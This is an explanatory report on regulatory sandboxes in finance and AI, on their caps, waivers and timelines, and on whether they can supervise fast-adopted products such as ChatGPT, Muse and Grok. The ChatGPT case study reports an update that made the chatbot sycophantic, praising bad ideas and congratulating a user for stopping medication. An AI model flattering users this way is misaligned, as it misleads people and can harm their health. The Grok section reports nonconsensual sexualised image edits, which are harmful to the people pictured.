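# Whether regulatory sandboxes can govern fast-adopted AI products

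## What a regulatory sandbox is and what governing an AI product would require

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a new product on real customers, within limits and under supervision, often waiving some of the usual rules during the test. The model comes from British financial regulation. In 2015 the UK Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, to find out whether such a scheme was feasible. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), published that November, proposed a "safe space" where businesses could try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The FCA took its first applications in June 2016, and regulators in other countries soon copied the idea. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental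 body of mostly wealthy countries, put the worldwide total at about one hundred in *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Under British law, a firm needs FCA authorisation or registration to carry out a regulated financial activity, such as giving investment advice, though there are some exemptions. A start-up therefore has to pay for a licence before it can find out whether anybody wants its product. Established firms already hold the licence, but they worry that the regulator might later take action over a product whose legal position was unclear at launch. The FCA estimated that this uncertainty can increase the time to market by about a third, at a cost of roughly 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. Those figures come from research on medical technology, so they are only a reason to think the cost in finance could be large.

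### One firm's way through the sandbox

Suppose a five-person firm, Larkfield, has built a program that asks customers about their income, savings and plans and then recommends investments. Larkfield is fictional, but automated advice was the FCA's first example of something to put in a sandbox.

Larkfield first has to apply. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it must show that the product falls within the regulator's remit, is genuinely new, will serve UK customers, and is likely to benefit them. It must also show that it is ready to test and needs the sandbox to do so. In judging need, the FCA counts it against an applicant if it already has a dedicated supervisor at the regulator, has a large compliance staff, or could answer its question without a live test. Firms of any size may apply, but a small firm with nobody else to ask can show need more easily.

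According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first check takes two to three weeks, and a fuller assessment, which goes to a panel of senior officials, takes another eight to twelve. An applicant that fails the first check gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. Larkfield passes and then has about four weeks to settle the details with a case officer, who is its main contact at the regulator from then on.

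They agree on a testing plan, which the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* require to include a timeline, measures of success, a limit on customers or transactions, safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. Larkfield also needs legal permission to give advice at all, so it applies separately for restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. Restricted authorisation was the tool the regulator used most in the sandbox's first year, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, its current page for applicants, also lists guidance on how a rule applies to a particular test, waivers of rules that are too difficult to meet, and letters promising no enforcement action while the test runs. The regulator can waive its own rules but not national or international law, and a no-enforcement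 letter doesn't change the firm's liability to its customers. A sandbox on this model exempts firms from much less than the name suggests, and the FCA's 2022 guide for applicants describes it as "not a regulatory exempt space".

The regulator must also protect Larkfield's customers. In 2015 it considered asking participants for informed consent, as doctors do in clinical trials. It saw that less experienced customers might not understand which rights they were giving up, and that the results would suffer because people who know they are in a test behave differently and cautious people stay out. It chose instead to agree safeguards case by case. Ordinary consumers always keep the right to complain, first to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the national compensation scheme covers them if the firm fails. For Larkfield, the case officer adds a further check. The program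 sends each customer a recommendation straight away, with an instruction not to act on it until a qualified human adviser has confirmed that it is suitable. A real firm tested automated advice this way during the sandbox's first year.

The test opens with a cap of, say, 400 customers and a testing period of six months. The cap is invented too, because the FCA publishes no standard number. The FCA promises a "strict limit" but also wants a group large enough to yield statistically relevant data, and these aims conflict. Three months in, Larkfield's advisers notice that the program keeps recommending funds that can't be sold quickly to people with irregular earnings. They stop the recommendations, and the firm rewrites that part of the program. The regulator learns of the fault when at most 400 customers have encountered it.

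When its testing period ends, Larkfield leaves the sandbox and has three months to submit a final report. If the test went well, it applies to have the restrictions on its licence lifted, after which it can sell to anyone. In other cases, the regulator may extend the test or change a rule that the test showed to be a bad fit, or the firm may give up. Every firm in the FCA's scheme must have a plan for closing its test at any moment with as little harm to customers as possible. In the first year, one firm used its plan because too few customers had signed up.

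### Two aims

Larkfield wanted to reach the market, and the regulator wanted to know what automated advice does to people. Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a sceptical review of the model's first decade, says sandboxes are meant to serve both aims by lowering the barriers that keep new products out and letting regulators learn about a technology while they supervise its trials. Regulatory learning is the knowledge that a regulator gains from a test and then uses in its rules, guidance or supervision. The FCA did not include it among the four benefits it listed in 2015, which were faster and perhaps cheaper launches, easier access to finance, more products and better consumer safeguards. Two years later, the FCA was calling the sandbox "an experiment for us as well as for the firms" and undertaking to use what it had learned in policymaking and supervision.

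In a case like Larkfield's, the aims fit together, since everyone benefited when the advisers caught the fault. But the aims can also conflict, because a firm would like a short test and a clean report, while a regulator that wants to know how a product fails has some reason to keep the test going until it does.

An innovation hub resembles a sandbox but does less, giving firms advice about regulation without live testing or waivers. The FCA opened one in 2014, a year before it proposed the sandbox, and now gives this advice through Innovation Pathways. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* describes an example of each. The Australian firm moneyGPS used Innovation Pathways to ask whether its digital guidance tool would need permission in Britain. It got an informal view and then looked for a British partner, without any customers trying the tool. Count Finance used the sandbox to run a fully automated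 advice app in the live market while the regulator examined how well the algorithm and the firm's internal controls worked.

Under ordinary licensing, by contrast, a firm must meet the full requirements at the outset, and can then serve customers without a cap on numbers or an end date. The regulator learns afterwards, through routine supervision and complaints. The FCA suggests this route to firms that have a finished product and no open questions about the rules.

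### The case for AI sandboxes

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, argued for extending the model to AI in a post for the Oxford Law Blogs (2023), partly because legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. When Ringe wrote two years later, legislators had still not passed it, ChatGPT had appeared, and he thought the text was already partly out of date. Once passed, the Act would be very hard to revise. A sandbox can change from one test to the next, so Ringe offers it as a middle way between strict rules written too early and no rules at all. He argues that it gives companies legal certainty and consumers supervised products, and that the two sides learn from each other.

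His condition is that the supervising authority must have real power to depart from the rules, because otherwise companies have no reason to take part. On that ground, he dismissed the sandbox article in the draft Act as little better than a marketing trick. He concedes that a sandbox may have poor safeguards or too narrow a scope, and that a good one is expensive to staff. He considers the expense small compared with the benefits of AI, but does not quantify either.

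The OECD puts more weight on evidence. An authority that has watched a product in use can better judge whether its rules fit. The OECD found that sandboxes in finance usually led to new guidance on how to interpret existing law, and less often to amendments. Its more recent *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* adds that supervised tests can reveal risks before a regulator applies its requirements at scale. It also says that sandboxes are less useful where risks are low or rules are well settled, and that turning test results into better rules remains difficult even in Korea, which has long experience with such experiments.

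This argument is stronger for AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* points out that a generative system can give different answers to the same question. A lawyer therefore cannot tell from its documentation whether it will comply with the law, so someone has to observe the system in use. The OECD's best example is a pilot in Singapore, in which a chatbot that handled questions safely in English leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. The pilot is good evidence for testing but weaker evidence for sandboxes like the FCA's, because it paired companies with specialist testers, who can enter a Mandarin prompt without any customer being present.

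People use the word "sandbox" loosely in AI policy. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) distinguishes a technical sandbox, where engineers measure properties such as accuracy and bias, from a regulatory one, where a company works with the authority that applies the law to it. Some schemes combine the two. The FCA (2025) now runs both kinds for AI in finance, with a "Supercharged Sandbox" for firms still experimenting and AI Live Testing for firms ready to use their systems in live markets. The live, supervised kind is the one that matters for governing a product already reaching the public.

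### Speed

If the FCA meets its quickest target at every stage before the test, Larkfield would finish its test about forty weeks after applying. This estimate leaves out the separate application for restricted authorisation. By comparison, some AI products have reached millions of users within days or weeks of release.

The forty weeks were a small burden for Larkfield, because it could not legally enter the market without a licence and the sandbox offered a way in. A company with a general-purpose chatbot usually needs no licence and can release it immediately. In 2023 the OECD foresaw a problem of scale in which too many firms would want places in a small programme, but a single firm can also create a problem of scale if its product is adopted quickly.

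To govern such a product, a regulator would need to start supervising it before most of its users adopt it, find out what harm it causes, and be able and willing to act on the findings. Whether a sandbox can meet these requirements depends on four questions.

The EU's AI sandboxes are voluntary, as the FCA's is, and a company that joins one accepts a cap and a supervisor in exchange for whatever the regulator offers. Whether the makers of fast-adopted products would join depends on which rules would otherwise hold them back and how far a few months' delay would set them back against their competitors.

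If they did enter, the limits would need to both contain exposure and reveal harm, as Larkfield's 400-customer cap had to. Four hundred customers were plenty to reveal Larkfield's fault because it was common and a human adviser read every recommendation. An AI product may have a rare fault, or one that appears only after months of use, and nobody may be reading the conversations.

To govern a product, a regulator must learn about problems in time to act. A final report on Larkfield is still useful a year later, because its program will have changed only a little and it will still have few customers. For a fast-adopted product, the useful period runs from the first sign of trouble until millions of people rely on the product. Within that period, someone at the regulator has to read the data, reach a view, and have the legal power to act.

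Running a sandbox may also weaken the regulator's independence. The regulator's case officer for Larkfield helped design the test, spoke with the firm for months and relied on it for most of the facts. A regulator needs that closeness to learn from a sandbox, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it oversees before the public's.

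## What sandbox laws and agreements provide

Sandbox laws differ considerably in how much they leave to the regulator. Larkfield and its case officer negotiated a limit of 400 customers, whereas in Arizona the legislature would have set the number. The difference matters for a fast-adopted product because a regulator can revise an agreement in weeks but has no power to revise a statute.

### Caps set by statute

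Arizona opened its sandbox for financial technology in 2018, under the state attorney general. The Arizona House of Representatives' *financial technology; digital assets program* (2025), a bill to rename the scheme, reprints the law in full. A firm may test a product for 24 months on up to 10,000 consumers. The attorney general may raise the cap to 17,500 if the firm has adequate capital, risk management processes and oversight by its managers. A firm seeking a full licence may ask for more time or an even higher cap, for which the law does not specify a number. The attorney general has thirty days to answer, and any extension or increase lasts a year at most.

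Arizona also limits sums of money. A firm that transmits payments may handle up to $2,500 per transaction and $25,000 per customer, or $15,000 and $50,000 if it meets the same tests of capital and oversight. Under the lower limits on customers and money, such a firm can move at most $250 million during its test. The legislature could set this ceiling because payments are measured in dollars. The harm from a chatbot's bad advice has no comparable unit, so a cap on an AI product can limit the number of people or conversations but does little to limit how much harm each person might suffer.

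In exchange, the firm is exempt from the state licensing laws that would otherwise cover its product, though the attorney general may decide that some still apply and must then tell the firm which ones. The state's consumer fraud law applies throughout. Before customers buy, they must receive a notice in English and Spanish that the product is a temporary test and that the state does not endorse it. At least thirty days before the 24 months end, the firm must either announce that it is leaving or ask for an extension. A firm that announces it is leaving has sixty days after the end to wind down, and a firm that does neither must stop when the period ends. A lender must keep servicing its loans or find someone else to do it.

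Nevada passed a similar law in 2019 and added a cap on the number of firms. Officials could approve at most three applications in each half of 2020 and five in each half of 2021 and 2022, or 26 in total. Their power to approve applications expired on 31 December 2022. In its *Annual Report on the Regulatory Experimentation Program for Product Innovation* (2023), the Nevada Department of Business and Industry describes the programme as effectively suspended. The department asked legislators to remove the expiry date and the quota. It also thought the limits on money transfers were too low for firms whose clients include large banks, and wanted to set limits for each test.

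### Terms set by agreement

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a sandbox in 2016 similar to the one run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. MAS and the applicant agree on limits for each test. MAS may relax requirements such as minimum capital or management experience, but it keeps its rules on customer confidentiality, handling customers' money and preventing money laundering.

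In 2019 MAS added Sandbox Express for a few activities whose risks it considers well understood, such as insurance broking and remittances. An Express applicant accepts preset terms, gets a decision within 21 days and can then test for nine months. Sandbox Plus, introduced in January 2022, admits early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it, and offers grants to first movers.

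MAS's Sandbox Express admits firms faster than the other schemes compared here. Arizona's attorney general has ninety days to decide on an application, and the FCA's own targets add up to between ten and fifteen weeks. MAS saves time by not negotiating, which it can do because insurance broking is an old business and it knows what to ask for. No regulator has comparable experience with a new kind of AI product, although one could gain it after a few similar tests.

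Utah relies most on contracts. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, in which the state grants a company a temporary waiver in return for safeguards and data. The Utah Code section *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2024) makes the agencies whose rules are at stake parties too, and requires every agreement to limit how the company uses its technology, including the number and types of users. Utah therefore keeps the numerical cap but lets the office and the company set the number. An agreement can also specify when the company owes its users restitution and how long it has to correct a breach before the state penalises it. Under the act as passed, agreements can last twelve months, with one extension of the same length.

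The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets an approved company test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. During that time, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the company for breaking a law that the state has waived. The company files quarterly reports on how the system performs and how the company is reducing risks. The state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, which include bans on systems built with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

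The EU's scheme offers the least relief. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company and a national authority agree on a sandbox plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it pays no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it still has to work towards meeting every requirement. The protection from fines covers other laws, such as data protection law, only where the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the sandbox and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any damage to third parties. The authority may suspend a test temporarily or permanently if it finds a risk that cannot be effectively reduced.

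Neither Article 57 of the EU AI Act nor Article 58, which covers procedure, caps the number of users. Under Article 58, the testing period should suit "the complexity and scale of the project", and the authority may extend it.

| Scheme | Who may enter | What it waives | Cap | Testing period | Exit | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | Firms of any size with a new product, UK customers and a need to test | Some of the FCA's own rules | Agreed for each test | Agreed for each test | Full licence, changed rule, extension or withdrawal | Consumers keep their rights to complain and claim compensation |
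| MAS sandbox, including Plus (Singapore) | Firms with a new financial service, or early adopters of a technology | Chosen requirements, such as minimum capital | Agreed for each test | Agreed for each test | Full compliance, extension or withdrawal | Duties over customers' money and data remain |
| MAS Sandbox Express (Singapore) | Firms in a few well-understood activities | Preset list | Preset terms | Nine months | Full compliance or withdrawal | Duties over customers' money and data remain |
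| Arizona | Anyone whose product has no widespread equivalent in the state | State licensing laws | 10,000 consumers; 17,500 with adequate capital and oversight | 24 months, plus up to a year while seeking a licence | Licence, or wind-down within 60 days | Consumer fraud law applies |
| Nevada | Firms with a new financial product | State licensing laws for banking, mortgages and related trades | Limits on customers and sums; three to five approvals per half-year | No approvals since the end of 2022 | No tests were running when approvals ended | Officials may keep chosen rules in force |
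| Utah (AI) | Companies that use, or want to use, AI in the state | Whatever each agreement lists | Set in each agreement | 12 months, extendable once by 12 | Ordinary law applies again | Each agreement may set restitution; laws outside it still apply |
| Texas (AI) | Companies with an AI system and a plan to reduce its risks | State laws named in the approval | None | 36 months, longer for good cause | Ordinary law applies again | Laws the state has not waived still apply |
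| EU AI Act | Companies developing an AI system, usually before release | Fines, not duties | None | Fitted to the project, extendable | Exit report, which is not an approval | Company liable to third parties |

The AI programmes mostly set user limits in a contract or plan rather than in law. This suits a product whose risks nobody can estimate in advance. If a regulator sees nothing go wrong among the first thousand users, it can admit ten thousand more without asking a legislature, and it can set separate terms for each phase.

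It also makes the limits harder to see from outside. Anyone can look up Arizona's cap, but in the EU the plan is a matter between the company and the authority. The exit report records what happened in the test and what the parties learned, and the authority may publish it only if the company agrees. National authorities must put annual reports, or abstracts of them, online, and these must cover incidents and lessons learned. But a yearly summary is of little use to someone who wants to know how many people are testing a chatbot this month.

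How a product leaves a sandbox is also less clear for AI than for finance. Arizona grants its extra year and its uncapped increase only to a firm that is pursuing a licence or other authorisation. A payments company can meet that condition, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no authorisation to pursue, so a regulator has no obvious final step at which to decide that the product is ready for everybody.

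### Entry is voluntary

Every scheme in the table is voluntary, as is the FCA's. Some AI companies have the same reason to join that Larkfield had. A system that prescribes drugs or gives legal advice may break the law without a waiver, and Utah's agreements can provide one.

Sandboxes give makers of ordinary chatbots little incentive to join. Texas can waive state rules that few chatbot makers have run into. The EU offers protection from fines, free guidance for small companies, and documents that may speed up a later assessment. Ringe argued that the draft Act gave companies no reason to join a sandbox because it allowed no real departure from the rules, and this criticism also applies to the final Act. The benefit of keeping the rules in place is that people who use a product inside the sandbox lose none of the Act's protections, at least on paper.

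A larger company may also have to pay. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register that reproduces the recitals of the Commission's final rules, small and medium-sized enterprises take part free unless costs are exceptional, while authorities may charge other participants the cost of the service. The fees are unlikely to deter a large AI company, but the administrative work might. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, drawn from financial sandboxes, that extra administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

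Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 allow the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, to open an EU-level sandbox for systems it directly oversees. These include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as most of the popular chatbots. The AI Office doesn't have to open this sandbox, and if it does, it must give priority to small and mid-sized companies. The priority makes sense as industrial policy, since start-ups have the least access to lawyers. It makes less sense as a way to supervise the products with the most users, because the companies that most need fast supervision get lower priority.

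Companies will also have to wait for the sandboxes. The original Act required every member state to have a national sandbox running by August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). It also set 2 December 2027 as the start of the Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) carries as *Artificial Intelligence* gives both 2027 dates.

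That leaves four months between the deadline for opening a sandbox and the day the rules apply. Authorities have three months to decide on an application, and the company and the authority must then agree on a plan. A company that applied on the day of the deadline could have about a month, or less, to test before the rules applied. Countries may open sandboxes earlier, and the Commission encourages pilots. In a country that waits until the deadline, the first tests would mostly take place after the companies needed the results.

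### Products already in use

EU law designs sandboxes for use before a product becomes popular and causes problems. Article 57 describes time-limited tests that take place before a system goes on the market. The draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), detailed rules that the European Commission released for comment that December, would have let authorities consider a system already on the market only if it was going to undergo "substantial modification". The Commission adopted the final regulation on 10 November 2026, and its recitals again describe sandboxes as a stage before market placement.

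The exception in the draft is narrow. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A company planning to turn its chatbot into a medical adviser could probably bring the new version into a sandbox, but the sandbox would not cover the version people already use or its effects on them.

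A company might apply in January for a system it plans to launch in the spring. If it releases the system in February in response to a rival's launch, it no longer has an unreleased system when the authority's three months run out in April. Under the draft rule, it would have lost its place unless it had a big enough change planned. A company competing with rivals therefore has to choose between the sandbox and its launch date before the authority has learned anything.

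Arizona's law has a similar effect because it defines an innovation as something with no "comparable widespread offering" in the state that the attorney general knows of. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry reported that Arizona had widened its scheme beyond finance to cover "other innovations", so the firm behind an AI product could in principle apply. But once a few million people have used a chatbot, a similar one no longer counts as an innovation, and the first chatbot's firm could hardly reduce its user base to 10,000 consumers.

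These rules make sense because a sandbox can limit harm only if most people have not yet encountered the product, and a waiver for something already on sale would look like an amnesty. But they leave regulators to deal with a successful product through ordinary investigation and enforcement, the slower tools that sandboxes were supposed to improve on.

### Where a waiver stops

A state can waive only its own law. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona's fintech sandbox* points out that participants must still comply with federal law and the law of other jurisdictions. To narrow this gap, Arizona treats a sandbox firm as holding a state licence where federal law requires one. This helps with federal rules that defer to the states, but firms must still follow federal agencies' own rules, such as those against unfair or deceptive practices.

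An Arizona waiver cannot help a firm serve customers in California. Arizona requires test consumers to be residents, except that for payments it may be enough for the customer to be in the state at the time. A lender that checks addresses can work within this rule. A chatbot company would have to build a separate version for Arizona, or treat only its Arizona users as part of the test while everyone else used the same product without any supervision. In the second case, the cap would not protect anyone outside Arizona, though the state might still learn something useful.

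The lawyers Frazier, Grant and Walter, whose 2020 paper the network summarises, want federal agencies to use their own exemption powers so that a firm exempted from a state rule doesn't still face the same requirement under federal rules. This would help firms, but several agencies would have to agree before a test could begin, which would take time unless they had agreed in advance.

The EU has dealt with this problem better than the United States, at least on paper. Under Article 58, participation in one country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects throughout the Union, so a company that has worked with the Spanish authority can show its exit report to a German one. The evidence and the protection from fines under the Act both carry over. Under the final rules, however, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell. Authorities and the private bodies that certify high-risk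 systems must take the report "positively into account", but they can still refuse.

### Proposals for wider waivers

Several governments now want broader waivers because narrow ones attract few companies. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in every sector, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed on them. Under this Council recommendation, national rules should set out who may take part, who is liable, how a product gets to market after testing, and how authorities stop an experiment that fails or could cause harm. The recommendation also allows for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and encourages countries to run tests across borders.

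Recommendations do not bind member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if countries compare results and find that they have all been waiving the same unnecessary rule. The benefit would be slow, and the proposal does not directly address a product that spreads within two weeks.

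Britain's proposal goes further on waivers. In October 2025 the government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, in which it could temporarily relax or suspend particular regulations for supervised AI tests in areas such as health care, transport and professional services. At present a product subject to medical, data protection and financial rules needs the consent of three regulators, none of which can set aside an act of Parliament. The Growth Lab would need new legislation to do so. The government offered two designs, one run centrally and the other by a lead regulator, and asked which protections the lab should not be able to relax, possibly including consumer and workers' rights. A central lab would be quicker when several regulators oversee a product, but it would let a body with a mandate for growth, and perhaps less knowledge of why a safety rule exists, decide whether to relax it.

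That worry is greater in the United States. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act. It would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal regulations that hinder them. The office would pass each request to the responsible agencies, which would have about three months to respond. An agency that missed the deadline would be treated as having no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the White House office. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed four times, up to a total of ten years.

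Cruz and the business groups behind the bill argue that federal agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone thought of AI, and that companies need room to experiment if the country is to stay ahead of China. Cruz has said that a sandbox is not a free pass, since applicants must explain the risks and how they will reduce them, and companies must still obey any laws not waived. Supporters also expect the waivers to produce evidence, because the office would report to Congress on which rules it had waived and which Congress might repeal. They see temporary waivers as a cautious way to deregulate, because Congress would repeal a rule only after companies had tried operating without it.

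Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the bill would make the public test subjects and safety rules optional. The criticism has some force, because an understaffed agency could have a rule waived by failing to answer a letter, and a political office could overrule an agency that did answer. With renewals, a waiver could last ten years, five times Arizona's testing period. By then a successful AI product would have gone through many versions, and most of its users would not know that a rule had ever applied. Supporters can reply that each renewal is a chance to stop, and they are right that two years is not unusual for a sandbox. But the office would be reviewing its own earlier decision, and the renewals would work as a check only if it examined the evidence carefully.

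The bill would fix one problem with state sandboxes by covering federal rules, which Arizona and Texas can't waive. It would not change state law, so a company with a federal waiver might still face enforcement by a state attorney general. It also sets no fixed cap on users, so a company would have no duty to start small. If the company's product already needs no licence, the waiver would be the only attraction.

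## AI products that reached millions within days or weeks

Most AI products spread slowly, but a few would exceed a typical sandbox's user cap on their first day. The table lists some of the fastest launches, with ChatGPT in 2022 for comparison. OpenAI and Meta announced some of the figures themselves, and the others are estimates by the bank UBS and by Appfigures and Sensor Tower, which track app downloads.

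| Product | Released | Time since release | Reach | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 30 November 2022 | 5 days | 1 million users | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT website | 30 November 2022 | About 2 months | 100 million monthly users | UBS |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot app | January 2025 | 18 days | 16 million downloads | Appfigures |
| Image generation inside ChatGPT | 25 March 2025 | About a week | 130 million users | OpenAI |
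| Sora, OpenAI's video app, by invitation only | 30 September 2025 | Under 5 days | 1 million downloads | OpenAI |
| Muse, Meta's AI agent | 8 September 2026 | 23 days | 5 million downloads | Sensor Tower |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | 40 days | 10.2 million US downloads | Sensor Tower |
| Muse | 8 September 2026 | About 6 weeks | More than 10 million accounts | Meta |

Muse is a personal agent that carries out tasks such as shopping or handling email for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it on 8 September, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that it was for people aged 18 and over. It started slowly compared with other products in the table. *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) reported 83,000 US iPhone downloads by 11 September. Even at that pace, it would have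 reached Arizona's cap of 10,000 consumers in less than a day. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that it had reached those figures by 1 October. Three weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Downloads and accounts overstate how many people rely on a product. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the company's results call that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily. Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026) gives a consistent estimate of 2.5 million daily users in mid-October, which is still 250 times Arizona's cap.

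Meta had unusual means of promoting Muse. About 3.6 billion people use its other services every day, and Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026). Only eleven other apps had ever reached 10 million US downloads as quickly. ChatGPT's phone app, released about six months after the website, had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days. The apps for the rival chatbots Grok and Claude had 500,000 and 200,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Muse持续“霸榜”，上线头40天美国下载量超1000万* (2026).

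A regulator can often tell in advance which products will spread quickly. The most likely are those launched by companies that already have a huge audience, and the fastest in the table was a feature that OpenAI added to a product people were already using. A small firm like Larkfield rarely grows that fast, so an ordinary sandbox could suit it well. Crude limits may not slow adoption, though. Sora's users needed an invitation, and it still reached a million downloads in under five days.

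Meta would also have lost its head start by joining a sandbox. Singapore's Sandbox Express, the quickest of the schemes described above, gives the regulator 21 days to decide on an application. OpenAI launched a rival product exactly 21 days after Meta launched Muse. Muse would not qualify for that scheme, but the dates give some idea of how much even a short wait matters in this market.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

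In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model, that made the chatbot too eager to please, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT extravagantly praising bad ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated a user for stopping their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

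On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what went wrong. When a company trains a model, it scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

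Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the new version. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

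A sandbox might well have let OpenAI's sycophantic update through too. The company had already run a small trial on real users, but the results were misleading because users liked being flattered. A regulator would have done better only if it had required a measure of sycophancy in the testing plan or taken the experts' doubts more seriously than OpenAI did. The second is plausible because a regulator has no launch date to protect, but it would have had to hold back a popular update based on a few people's impressions.

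ChatGPT's number of users and the pace of its updates would also have been obstacles. A trial on 1% of its weekly users would have given the update to 5 million people. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, it would release about four in the forty weeks that Larkfield took to get one product through the sandbox.

No law required OpenAI to get permission before changing its model, and the company withdrew the update without a regulator's order. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began a related inquiry that September, more than four months after the withdrawal. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

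### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any picture posted there. People began asking it to undress women in photographs, and the results appeared in public replies.

A warning had come in August, when xAI released a video generator with a "spicy" setting and it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a journalist at The Verge who had not asked for nudity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, later extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around the new year, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total covers all sexualised images, so it does not show how many X's users made without the consent of the person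 pictured, though even a small fraction would mean many victims.

In the first days of January, X left the tool running but threatened to punish users who made illegal images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted the company urgently on 5 January. On 9 January X limited image requests made in public replies to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

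A capped test would have caught this fault more easily than it would have caught the sycophantic update, because users went looking for the fault and anybody could recognise the result. A few hundred testers would probably have produced examples on the first day. A regulator with the power to stop the test could then have insisted on a fix before X opened the feature to everyone. Even without a regulator, X could have found the fault in a small trial of its own.

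But X had no reason to apply to a sandbox. It needed no licence to add image editing, and no sandbox could have waived the criminal law on sexual images of children. The only legal duty close to a pre-launch check was in the EU's rules for very large platforms (described at the end of this section), which required X to assess the feature's risks without a regulator watching a trial.

The countries that blocked Grok acted about two weeks after the feature spread, which is quick for a government. The campaign group estimates that most of the 3 million images had already appeared by then.

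### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Regulators can move faster when they already have the power to stop a product. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. According to its privacy policy, the company stored users' data on servers in China. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, on what legal basis and where it stored the data, and gave the company 20 days to answer.

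By 29 January, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly unsatisfactory. On 30 January, ten days after R1's release, it ordered the companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

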